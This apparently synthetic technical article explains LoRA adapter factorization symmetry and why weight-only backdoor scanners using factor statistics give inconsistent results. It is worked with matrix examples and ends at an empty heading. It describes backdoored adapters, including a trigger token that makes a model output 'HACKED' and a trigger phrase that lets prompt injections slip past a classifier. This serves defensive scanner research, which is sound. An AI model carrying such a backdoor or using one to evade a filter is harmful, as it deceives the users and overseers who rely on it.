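# Factorization symmetry in LoRA adapters and backdoor scanners that do not depend on it

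## LoRA adapters, backdoors and scanners that read only weights

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file that changes how a large language model behaves without altering the model's own weights, the numbers learned in training. People train adapters to fit a general model to a particular task, such as sorting messages or writing code, and share them on public hubs for anyone to download and attach to the matching model. Some adapters may carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase. A weight-only scanner is a program that checks an adapter's stored numbers for backdoors without running the model. An adapter stores its change to the model as two matrices, but the model uses only their product, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. A scanner that measures the two matrices separately can therefore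 pass one adapter and flag another that behaves identically.

### What an adapter stores

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that fits a finished model to a task, adjusts every entry in every table. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the tables and trained a correction to some of them. Their hypothesis was that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the matrices it applies to, simple enough to pass through a narrow channel. For a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the adapted model computes

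h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

where x is the input list and h the output list. The factor A has r rows and d_in columns, and the factor B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small (8 and 16 are common choices), and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. The whole correction, ΔW = (α/r)BA, is the update. Each weight matrix that receives one is a module, for instance the query projection of layer 3, which is one of the matrices in the model's attention mechanism.

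The matrix product BA means "apply A, then apply B". Suppose r = 1, A is the single row (1, 2, 2), and B is the single column (3, 4). For the input (1, 1, 1), A multiplies entry by entry and adds, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. B then multiplies 5 by 3 and by 4 to give the output (15, 20). Computing BA first gives a matrix with rows (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8), which takes (1, 1, 1) to the same output in one step. For any r, each of the r rows of A produces one number from the input, and the output is the sum of the columns of B, each multiplied by its corresponding number.

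Thin factors take little space to store. A module needs r(d_in + d_out) numbers, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), while the full matrix needs d_in × d_out. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, a 128-fold reduction. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value projections of GPT-3, at rank 4, which cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

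LoRA training originally began with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. A affects the output only through B, which is zero at first, so the first gradient step changes only B. Hugging Face's adapter-training library, PEFT, also starts from a random A and a zero B by default, but its documentation page *LoRA* lists several alternatives. PiSSA fills the factors from the strongest directions of the base matrix. MiCA takes B from the weakest directions, keeps it fixed and trains A from zero. Two adapters for the same task can therefore have quite different factors merely because their training began differently.

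Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes how an adapter is saved. The file adapter_model.safetensors holds two entries for every module, with names ending in lora_A.weight and lora_B.weight, but not their product. The rank and α are in a second file, adapter_config.json, so calculating the true size of an update requires both files. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes an adapter with r = 16 and α = 32 for a base model of half a billion weights. The adapter has 8.8 million numbers and takes up about 35 megabytes. Its scaling constant α/r is 2. Switching on use_rslora in the configuration file replaces α/r with α/√r, which would raise the constant to 8 and make the update from the same stored matrices four times as large.

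### Backdoors in shared adapters

A backdoored model behaves in two ways, depending on whether the input contains a trigger. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, write this as a function with two cases:

f(x) = f_clean(x) if the trigger is absent from x
f(x) = f_toxic(x) if the trigger is present in x

A backdoor's trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence, or something harder to notice, such as a sentence structure or a biblical style. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) gives a simple example of an adapter that works normally until the token "cf" appears, then outputs "HACKED".

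Lelle (2026) describes a more realistic case in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A developer downloads an adapter that labels incoming text as benign or as a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack a model's instructions. If the adapter has a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger phrase can get an injection past the filter. Lelle compared a clean adapter of this kind with a fully backdoored one. Both labelled 95.7% of ordinary test messages correctly, so a user could not tell them apart by ordinary test scores, the evidence users are most likely to check. With the trigger phrase in front of the injections, the clean adapter let 1.7% of them through and the backdoored one let through all of them.

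Security specialists treat this as a supply-chain risk, meaning one that enters a product through parts made by outsiders. The base model usually comes from a known publisher, and users can verify the file by its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. The adapter may come from a stranger, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that it can change the model's behaviour without altering the verified weights. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, includes malicious LoRA adapters. Sun and colleagues counted just over 10,000 adapters on Hugging Face in January 2024, while Lelle puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. No institution reviews adapters before people use them, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*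 (2026).

Some standard remedies for other software also apply to adapters. The lifecycle survey recommends signed files, hashes and records of origin, and Red Hat complains that people who would sign a container image before deploying it do not sign adapters. Signing is worth doing, but it only establishes who published a file and that nobody altered it afterwards, not whether the publisher put a backdoor in it.

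### Why a hub might read only the weights

Hubs that want to check adapters for backdoors rarely have the training data to audit. They could instead run each adapter on test inputs and watch for odd behaviour, but this works well only if some input comes close to the trigger, and a hub has no way of knowing which inputs do. Lelle tried this with a list of 21 phrases that included the trigger and five phrases resembling it. A statistic computed from the adapter's answers ranked every backdoored adapter above every clean one. Lelle then removed those six phrases. At a threshold that cleared all four clean adapters, the same statistic missed 5 of the 30 backdoored ones. The backdoors it missed were all weak or unreliable.

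Some scanners can run the model without guessing the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the base model and the adapted model internally represent the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. In its tests, five kinds of backdoored adapter disturbed this contrast much more than a clean adapter did. But those backdoors all make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is less clear that a backdoor with another purpose would disturb the same contrast. The method also has to load the base model. On a model with 8 billion weights, it took about 15 seconds per adapter and 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas Lelle's weight statistic, for a smaller base model, took under a second on an ordinary processor.

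Running 200,000 adapters at 15 seconds each would occupy one graphics card for about five weeks. A large hub could manage that, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they argue that execution is too slow for a hub. A better reason to look at weights is that the trigger is unknown. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) add a practical reason in *W2T*, a study of what adapter weights reveal in general. Many shared adapters have incomplete descriptions and no usable test set, so the weight file may be the only reliable evidence.

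Sun and colleagues assume a defender who has the adapter's weights but does not know its training data, training settings, trigger or intended task. The usual way to build a scanner for this defender is to train many adapters, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, compute a set of numbers from the weights of each, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The scanner needs no trigger when it runs, although its developers had to choose triggers for the backdoored training examples. If it flags an adapter, someone still has to run the model to identify the trigger.

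### Measuring an update and scoring a scanner

The simplest number to compute from a matrix is its Frobenius norm, a measure of overall size. Square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root:

‖M‖_F = √(Σ m_ij²)

This extends Pythagoras's theorem to more than two dimensions. If each entry is a coordinate along its own perpendicular axis, the norm is the straight-line distance from the origin. For the small product above, with rows (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8), the squared entries add up to 225, so the norm is 15. The norm of an update roughly measures how much the adapter changes a module, but not what kind of change it makes.

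The singular value decomposition, or SVD, gives a finer description. It splits a matrix into separate channels, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Here v_k is the k-th input direction, u_k is the output direction it maps to, and σ_k, the singular value, is the strength of the channel. All the directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention the strongest channel comes first, and the list of singular values is called the matrix's spectrum. A 2 × 2 matrix maps a circle of radius 1 to an ellipse whose longer and shorter half-axes have lengths σ₁ and σ₂. The small product has only one channel, which takes the input direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) to the output direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 15. An update built from factors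 of rank r has at most r channels with nonzero strength.

The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the square of its Frobenius norm. A matrix with singular values 5 and 0 therefore has the same norm, 5, as one with singular values 4 and 3, although the first acts along one direction and the second along two. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect backdoors to be closer to the first pattern, reasoning that a simple rule from trigger to response can dominate an update.

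Every scanner gives each adapter a suspicion score, and papers usually summarize how good the scores are with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUC or ROC-AUC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose three backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored adapter scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

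AUROC does not specify the threshold for flagging an adapter. That threshold matters a good deal for a hub, because most uploads are presumably clean. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of 200,000 clean adapters produces 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

### Two matrices in the file, one product in the model

The adapter file stores B and A separately, but with the scaling constant fixed, the model's output depends only on their product BA. In the small example, doubling B to (6, 8) and halving A to (0.5, 1, 1) leaves the product and every output unchanged. The norm of the product is still 15, but the norm of B rises from 5 to 10 and that of A falls from 3 to 1.5. Han and colleagues note that any invertible r × r matrix gives another such pair. Published scanners handle this differently. Sun and colleagues feed their classifier the multiplied-out products, which for Llama-2-7B means 64 matrices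 of 4096 × 4096 numbers. Lelle computes the norm of BA but also the logarithm of ‖B‖/‖A‖, a ratio that rises fourfold in the example although the adapter's behavior is unchanged. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) calls a model GL-invariant if it takes adapters as input and gives the same output for every such pair. A scanner's designer has to choose between reading the update BA, which determines what the adapter does, and reading the factors, which also depend on how someone trained and saved the adapter.

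## Which changes to the two factors leave the update unchanged

Anyone can rewrite an adapter's two factors without changing their product by inserting a matrix and its inverse between them. Let M be an r × r matrix with an inverse M⁻¹, so that MM⁻¹ is the identity matrix I, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Replace B with BM and A with M⁻¹A. Regrouping a matrix product does not change its value, so

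(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BIA = BA

This replacement is a refactorization. M can be any invertible r × r matrix, and these matrices form the general linear group GL(r). They are a group because refactorizing with M and then with N is the same as refactorizing once with MN, and refactorizing with M⁻¹ undoes M. A pair's orbit is the set of all pairs that refactorization can produce from it. M can differ from module to module, so *Learning on LoRAs* treats the symmetry of an adapter with L modules as L separate copies of GL(r).

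Take a module with three inputs, three outputs and rank 2:

B has rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, 0)
A has rows (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0)

Their product has rows (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0). Let M have rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so M⁻¹ has rows (1, −3) and (0, 1). Then BM has rows (1, 4), (1, 2), (0, 0), and M⁻¹A has rows (2, −3, 0), (0, 1, 0). The first row of the new product is 1·(2, −3, 0) + 4·(0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0), and the second is 1·(2, −3, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 0) = (2, −1, 0). The third row is still zero, so the update is unchanged.

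In the example, the original A maps the input (1, 1, 1) to the intermediate numbers 2 and 1, which B maps to the output (3, 1, 0). The rewritten A produces −1 and 1 instead, and the rewritten B maps those to the same output. M⁻¹ changes the r numbers that pass from A to B, M reverses the change, and no other part of the model uses those numbers. A single column of B therefore has no fixed meaning. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) concludes that ranking an adapter's r components by importance for pruning makes sense only if the training method singles out one factor pair among the equivalent ones.

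### The converse for full-rank factors

If B and A have full rank, refactorization produces every pair with the same product. B has full rank when none of its r columns is a linear combination of the others, and A has full rank when the same holds for its r rows. Suppose B, A, B′ and A′ all have full rank and B′A′ = BA. Lemma 3 of *Learning on LoRAs* shows that some M in GL(r) then satisfies B′ = BM and A′ = M⁻¹A; only one M does.

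The proof needs a way to cancel the factors, which are not square and so have no ordinary inverse. Full rank makes the small matrices BᵀB and A′A′ᵀ invertible (ᵀ exchanges rows and columns), and this supplies one-sided inverses:

B⁺ = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, with B⁺B = I
A′⁺ = A′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹, with A′A′⁺ = I

Multiplying both sides of B′A′ = BA on the right by A′⁺ gives B′ = BM, where M = AA′⁺. Substituting BM for B′ in the original equation gives BMA′ = BA, and multiplying this on the left by B⁺ gives MA′ = A. A product never has a higher rank than either of its factors, and A has rank r, so M must also have rank r. M is therefore invertible, and A′ = M⁻¹A. M is also unique, because if BM = BN for some matrix N, multiplying on the left by B⁺ gives M = N.

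The same algebra gives M = B⁺B′ when both pairs are known. In the running example, BᵀB = 2I, so B⁺ = ½Bᵀ, and B⁺B′ has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). This is the matrix M that produced the second pair.

An invariant feature is a number or vector that is computed from an adapter and does not change under refactorization. By the lemma, two full-rank pairs with the same product lie in the same orbit, so every invariant feature has the same value for both and is therefore a function of the product. The product is itself a complete invariant, meaning one that differs whenever the updates differ (with the scaling constant fixed). A designer who uses only invariant features loses information about how someone trained or saved the adapter, but not about what the adapter does.

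Refactorization can greatly change individual columns of B, but it cannot change the space the columns span. The matrix P_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ projects any vector onto that space, and *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that BM has the same projection matrix as B. In the running example, the space is the plane of the first two outputs, so the third row of B is zero in every refactorization. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses this property to compare factors from different training runs by measuring how much their spanned spaces overlap, ignoring the individual entries.

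Papers on training methods often call this freedom gauge symmetry, a term from physics. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes the set of rank-r matrices as the set of full-rank factor pairs "divided by" GL(r), with each orbit collapsed to a single point.

### When a factor has lower rank

The converse fails if a factor does not have full rank. Training usually starts with B = 0 and a random A, so two adapters with different random seeds both have an initial update of zero. But no M turns one adapter into the other, because the rows of M⁻¹A span the same space as the rows of A, and two random draws of 16 rows in 4,096 dimensions practically never span the same space.

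A partly trained factor can cause the same problem. Suppose the second column of B in the running example were zero. The second row of A would then have no effect, so changing it from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) would leave the product unchanged, but no M makes that change. M may also not be unique, since every M connects the pair to itself if both factors are zero.

A feature that refactorization leaves unchanged can therefore differ between two adapters that behave identically. One example is the projection onto A's row space, which in a module with B = 0 depends on the random seed and is unrelated to the module's behaviour. So it is safer to define adapters as equivalent when their updates are equal than when they are in the same orbit.

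*Learning on LoRAs* notes that the exceptions have measure zero among all factor pairs, so ordinary training should almost never produce one exactly. But an untrained module keeps its B at exactly zero, and some file conversions deliberately produce rank-deficient factors. The lemma still holds for factors that are only close to rank-deficient, but computing M from them requires inverting a nearly singular matrix, which magnifies rounding errors.

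### How much freedom M gives

M has r² entries, and a small enough change to any of them keeps it invertible, so refactorization has r² degrees of freedom per module. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, the two factors have 131,072 entries in total. Refactorization accounts for 256 of these degrees of freedom, or about 0.2%, and the remaining 130,816 describe the update.

In the running example, the two factors hold 12 numbers, and subtracting 2² = 4 leaves 8. Counting from the update itself gives the same result. It is a 3 × 3 matrix with 9 entries, and having rank 2 imposes one condition on them, that the determinant is zero, which leaves 8.

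A share of 0.2% sounds negligible, but the count says nothing about how far the factors can move. Choosing M = 1000·I multiplies every entry of B by 1000 and divides every entry of A by 1000. Several kinds of refactorization have names of their own. Applied to the running example, they give the following factors (the third row of BM is always zero):

| Refactorization | Rows of M | First two rows of BM | Rows of M⁻¹A |
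|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (2, 2), (2, −2) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) |
| Sign flip | (−1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) |
| Reordering | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0) |
| Rotation | (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, −0.2), (−0.2, −1.4) | (1.2, 0.8, 0), (−1.6, 0.6, 0) |
| Shear | (1, 3), (0, 1) | (1, 4), (1, 2) | (2, −3, 0), (0, 1, 0) |

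Rescaling can also use a different number for each component. Sign flips, reorderings and rotations are all orthogonal matrices, for which M⁻¹ = Mᵀ. They rotate or reflect the vector of r intermediate numbers without changing its length. By the singular value decomposition, any invertible M, including a shear, is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a rescaling of each component and another orthogonal matrix. A feature that is unchanged by every orthogonal M and every such rescaling is therefore unchanged by every M in GL(r).

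All of this concerns a finished adapter. If training continues, equivalent pairs can drift apart, because the gradient of each factor depends on the other. Write G for the gradient with respect to the product. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes B to B − ηGAᵀ. Starting from BM and M⁻¹A instead, and translating the result back by multiplying by M⁻¹, gives

B − ηGAᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

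The two agree for every gradient only if M is orthogonal (MMᵀ = I). With M = 2I, the step in B is a quarter of the size it should be. According to *LoRA Done RITE* (2024), most optimizers commonly used for LoRA fail this test even when M only rescales the factors by a single number. So how the adapter's author initially splits an update's size between B and A can affect what the adapter later learns, although it doesn't change what the adapter currently does.

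### Padding the rank and trading alpha

Two other rewrites leave the update unchanged but lie outside GL(r). The first stores the factors at a higher rank than they need. Appending any column to B and a row of zeros to A adds nothing to the update. The running example could gain a third column (7, 7, 7) in B and a third row (0, 0, 0) in A. No 2 × 2 matrix M relates the original pair to the padded one, since their shapes differ. The padded pair has a larger symmetry group, GL(3), and refactoring it with a 3 × 3 matrix from that group can mix the empty component into the others so that no row or column is all zeros.

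Two components can also cancel, as when B contains the same column twice and the corresponding rows of A are a and −a. Padding an adapter increases r, so α must also change to keep the scaling constant α/r the same. Going from a stored rank of 8 to 16 requires doubling α, or multiplying it by √2 if the configuration uses α/√r. Han and colleagues handle surplus rank by listing the update's singular values, where each surplus component appears as a zero at the end.

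The other rewrite changes α and rescales the factors to compensate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) writes the update as αBA, so doubling α and halving B leaves it unchanged. With the usual constant α/r, the running example has the same update with α = 2, which makes the constant 1, or with α = 8 and a B one quarter the size.

Unlike refactorization, moving scale between the factors and the scaling constant changes the stored product BA. A feature computed from BA alone therefore passes any test that refactors the adapter with random matrices M, but still gives different values for identical updates. Multiplying BA by the scaling constant from the configuration file before measuring anything fixes this.

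### Variants of LoRA

Many adapters on public hubs come from modified versions of LoRA. Some change only the training, such as LoRA+ (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024), which gives B a higher learning rate than A and stores the same two factors. QLoRA, a comparison method in *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024), stores the frozen base in 4-bit numbers but keeps B and A in full precision. In both variants, the update still depends on B and A only through their product, so both keep the full GL(r) symmetry.

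PiSSA keeps it too, but the product means something different. The method starts B and A from the strongest channels of W₀ and subtracts those channels from the base, which leaves a residual matrix W_res to freeze. After training, the model uses W_res + B′A′. Relative to the original base the update is

ΔW = B′A′ − B₀A₀ = [B′ B₀] · [A′ ; −A₀]

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting factors. The first bracket sets two matrices side by side and the second stacks one on top of the other. (The scaling constant is 1 here, as in the PiSSA experiments.) Meng and colleagues recommend sharing adapters in this converted form, an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2r whose symmetry group is GL(2r). A PiSSA adapter converted before any training has nonzero factors that cancel exactly. A scanner that multiplied out the unconverted factors would mostly measure the strongest channels of the base model.

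DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction. Its adapted matrix is

W = (W₀ + BA) · diag(m / ‖W₀ + BA‖_c)

Here ‖·‖_c lists the lengths of the columns, m is a learned vector of new lengths, and diag multiplies each column by its own number. *ChainDoRA* (2026) points out that the directional part still consists of LoRA's two rank-r factors. They enter the formula only through their product, so GL(r) remains a symmetry, and refactoring them does not change m. *Learning on LoRAs* suggests giving m directly to a classifier as an extra invariant feature.

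However, a DoRA adapter's behaviour does not quite determine the product BA and m. If BA only lengthens one column of W₀ without changing its direction, dividing by the column length cancels the change, and the model behaves as if BA were zero. Only the final matrix W removes this ambiguity, and computing it requires the base weights.

AdaLoRA changes the symmetry group itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, write the update as PΛQ, where P has the shape of B, Q has the shape of A, and Λ is a diagonal r × r matrix, stored as a list of r numbers λ₁, …, λ_r. There are now two places to insert an invertible matrix:

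PΛQ = (PM)(M⁻¹ΛN)(N⁻¹Q)

The middle matrix has to stay diagonal because the file stores only its diagonal entries. If no λ is zero, we can choose any invertible M and any new diagonal matrix Λ′ with no zeros on its diagonal. Setting N = Λ⁻¹MΛ′ then turns the middle matrix into Λ′. This gives r² + r free numbers, r more than ordinary LoRA has.

AdaLoRA's training removes most of that freedom by adding a penalty that pushes P and Q towards PᵀP = I and QQᵀ = I, the conditions that singular vectors satisfy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to classify sentiment, both parts of the penalty fell to around 0.001 early in training. If the conditions held exactly, replacing P with PM would preserve them only if M were orthogonal, and the same is true of N. The new diagonal would then satisfy Λ′² = MᵀΛ²M. When the λs are nonzero and all differ in absolute value, M can only reorder the components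 and flip their signs, and N must reorder them in the same way. The signs of a column of P and the matching row of Q can flip independently, because the sign of λ can change to compensate. That leaves 4ʳ·r! equivalent versions, or 32 at rank 2, whereas ordinary LoRA has a continuum of them.

A scanner cannot rely on those conditions, because anyone can rewrite the matrices after training. Treating B = PΛ and A = Q as an ordinary pair is simpler. That pair may well lack full rank, because AdaLoRA prunes a component by setting its λ to zero but keeps its vectors in P and Q in case they prove useful later.

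Kronecker adapters have much less freedom. *KronA* (Edalati, Tahaei and colleagues, 2022) swaps the matrix product for the Kronecker product U ⊗ V, which replaces each entry u_ij of U with the block u_ij V. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) = (3, 4, 6, 8). If U ⊗ V = U′ ⊗ V′ and the product is not zero, comparing any nonzero block shows that V′ is a multiple of V. The only equivalent pairs are therefore (cU, V/c) for a nonzero number c, such as (2, 4) ⊗ (1.5, 2) in the example. KronA also multiplies the product by a fixed scale factor, and rescaling U or V can offset a change in that factor, as with α.

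Two variants in the image-generation library that *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (2023) describes reintroduce matrix symmetries. LoKr can split the right-hand Kronecker factor into two low-rank matrices, which adds a GL(r) symmetry to the scale symmetry. LoHa multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry. Each product has its own GL(r) symmetry, and multiplying a row or column of one product by a nonzero number while dividing the same row or column of the other by that number also leaves the update unchanged. A scanner that accepts several adapter types needs each file's type to determine which differences to ignore.

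### Why neurons cannot usually change places

Networks trained from scratch have a better-known symmetry. Two successive layers compute W₂s(W₁x), where the function s acts on each hidden neuron separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way renumbers the hidden neurons and leaves the output unchanged. A layer with n hidden neurons has n! such orderings. Much of the earlier work on models that take other networks' weights as input focused on this symmetry.

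Adapters mostly lack the neuron-reordering symmetry because the base is frozen. Renumbering the neurons of the adapted layer would mean replacing W₀ + BA with Π(W₀ + BA), where Π is a matrix that reorders rows. But the adapter can change only the update, so reordering its rows gives W₀ + ΠBA, which applies the corrections to the wrong neurons. If someone swapped the first two rows of the update in the running example, the first output would receive the second output's correction, (2, −1, 0). Model merging gives some support for this. *Learning on LoRAs* notes that neuron reorderings seriously hinder attempts to average models trained from scratch, but that simple methods merge fine-tuned models well.

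Exchanging two hidden neurons changes W₁ and W₂ by a rank-1 matrix each, so an adapter with unused rank in both modules could exchange a few neurons. This would alter its updates but not the model's behaviour. At rank r, an adapter can produce only reorderings that amount to r swaps or fewer, a tiny fraction of the n! possibilities. Adapters that contain such swaps should be rare, but a scanner that computes its features from one module at a time would treat them as different from equivalent adapters without the swaps, even if it were invariant under all of GL(r).

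## Checking which scanner statistics depend on the factorization

We can check whether a statistic depends on the factorization by writing it as a formula in B and A, substituting BM and M⁻¹A, and seeing whether M cancels. M cancels in ‖BA‖ because BMM⁻¹A = BA, but it remains in ‖B‖, which becomes ‖BM‖. One M that changes the statistic's value is enough to prove dependence, but proving independence requires an argument that covers every M. The easiest such argument is usually to show that the statistic is a function of BA.

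The table below sorts some statistics a scanner might use. The original pair is the running example. The shear uses the same M as before, with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the rescaling multiplies B by 10 and divides A by 10. The leading share is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. Flattening the factors means listing all the entries of B and A as one vector.

| Statistic | Depends on the factorization? | Original pair | After the shear | After rescaling by 10 |
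|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖B‖ | Yes | 2 | 4.69 | 20 |
| ‖A‖ | Yes | 2.24 | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| ln(‖B‖/‖A‖) | Yes | −0.11 | 0.23 | 4.49 |
| ‖B‖·‖A‖ | Yes | 4.47 | 17.55 | 4.47 |
| Singular values of B | Yes | 1.41, 1.41 | 4.67, 0.43 | 14.14, 14.14 |
| Leading share of B | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Largest entry of B, relative to its root-mean-square entry | Yes | 1.22 | 2.09 | 1.22 |
| Cosine similarity to the original pair, factors flattened | Yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
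| Position of the largest factor entry | Yes | A, row 1, column 1 | B, row 1, column 2 | four-way tie in B |
| ‖BA‖ | No | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Singular values of BA | No | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41 |
| Leading share of BA | No | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-left entry of BA | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Column space of B, at full rank | No | first two outputs | first two outputs | first two outputs |
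| Row space of A, at full rank | No | first two inputs | first two inputs | first two inputs |

The leading share of B can mislead a scanner because it depends on the factorization. In the original pair, B's columns (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are orthogonal and equally long, so neither direction dominates. The shear adds three times the first column to the second, which gives (1, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0). These are almost parallel, and one direction now accounts for 92% of the total. A scanner that looked for a dominant direction in B would find a strong one, although the update's singular values are still 2√2 and √2.

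Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 raises log(‖B‖/‖A‖) by 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. Other multipliers can give this statistic any value. Cosine similarity between flattened factors also depends on the factorization. With M = −I, every entry of both factors changes sign, so two adapters that behave identically have a similarity of −1, the lowest possible value.

Some refactorizations leave several of the dependent statistics unchanged. Rescaling changes ‖B‖ and ‖A‖ but not ‖B‖·‖A‖, while the shear almost quadruples that product. Rotations change the individual entries of each factor but not its norm or singular values. A designer who tested only rescaled copies would therefore wrongly accept the product of norms, and testing only rotated copies would lead to the same mistake with ‖B‖.

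Reading B and A separately is not a fault in itself. The squared norm of the update, for example, is also

‖BA‖² = tr(BᵀB · AAᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Refactorization changes both r × r matrices on the right, but the changes cancel in the trace. In the running example, the original pair gives 2·4 + 2·1 = 10, and the sheared pair gives 26 − 18 − 18 + 20 = 10. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, similarly compute the singular values of BA from the two factors without ever forming the full product. Their scanner also splits each update by attention head, the units that an attention layer divides its work among. This is safe too. A head corresponds to certain rows of B, whereas M mixes only the columns, so the product of those rows with A stays the same.

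*AltLoRA* (2025) uses the unchanging column and row spaces in a training method, projecting onto both so that its steps agree for equivalent factor pairs. Statistics that combine modules inherit the properties of their parts, so the spread of ‖BA‖ across an adapter's modules is independent of the factorization, but the spread of ‖B‖ is not. *Learning on LoRAs* applies the same rule to whole classifier inputs, in that raw flattened factors depend on the factorization, while the singular values and entries of the product do not.

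### Why a dependent statistic can score well

Statistics of the factors can still separate clean from backdoored adapters on a benchmark. One weight statistic that Lelle tested, the average log(‖B‖/‖A‖), had an AUROC of 0.87 on adapters for one base model and 1.00 on six adapters for another. Nobody had refactorized these adapters after training, which produces one particular factorization of each update.

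Gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, shows how. As before, G is the gradient with respect to BA, and a dot over a matrix marks its rate of change. The chain rule gives

Ḃ = −GAᵀ
Ȧ = −BᵀG

Multiply the first equation on the left by Bᵀ and the second on the right by Aᵀ. Both right-hand sides become −BᵀGAᵀ, so BᵀḂ = ȦAᵀ. Adding each side to its own transpose gives

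d/dt (BᵀB) = d/dt (AAᵀ)

The r × r matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any two successive linear layers, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the result applies to A and B inside a language model. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same law for longer chains of linear layers, with one conserved matrix for each hidden layer.

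The law follows from the refactorization symmetry. Every pair in an orbit has the same loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. Gradient flow changes the update but never moves along an orbit from one equivalent pair to another.

Standard LoRA training starts with B = 0 and a random A₀, which fixes the conserved matrix at −A₀A₀ᵀ. The diagonal entries of BᵀB add up to ‖B‖² and those of AAᵀ to ‖A‖², so

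‖B‖² = ‖A‖² − ‖A₀‖²

Dividing by ‖A‖² gives the squared norm ratio:

(‖B‖/‖A‖)² = 1 − ‖A₀‖²/‖A‖²

The ratio starts at 0 and approaches 1 as A grows, but never reaches it. The random seed barely affects the ratio, because at rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, ‖A₀‖² is the sum of 65,536 squared random numbers and varies by well under 1% from seed to seed. Among adapters trained this way, the norm ratio mostly measures how strongly training has changed the module.

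The connection between update size and norm ratio is exact for a module with one input and one output, where the factors are single numbers b and a and the update is ba. If a starts at 1, then under gradient flow the ratio b/a is 0.10 when the update reaches 0.1, 0.41 when it reaches 0.5, and 0.78 when it reaches 2. Lelle's backdoored adapters had slightly larger updates on average than the clean ones, so their higher norm ratios are not surprising.

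The conservation law also restricts which factor pairs training can produce. Gradient flow from B = 0 keeps BᵀB − AAᵀ equal to −A₀A₀ᵀ, which has no positive diagonal entries. In the original pair of the running example, BᵀB − AAᵀ has diagonal entries −2 and 1, so gradient flow from B = 0 could not have produced that pair, although it could produce others with the same update.

The restriction is only partial because the conserved matrix is symmetric, so at rank 16 it has 136 independent entries, while M has 256 degrees of freedom. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that linear networks have no further independent conserved quantities. The rest of the factorization depends on the random initialization and the training path, so the norm ratio can be comparable between two seeds, but the position of the largest entry usually is not.

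### How the training recipe changes the norm ratio

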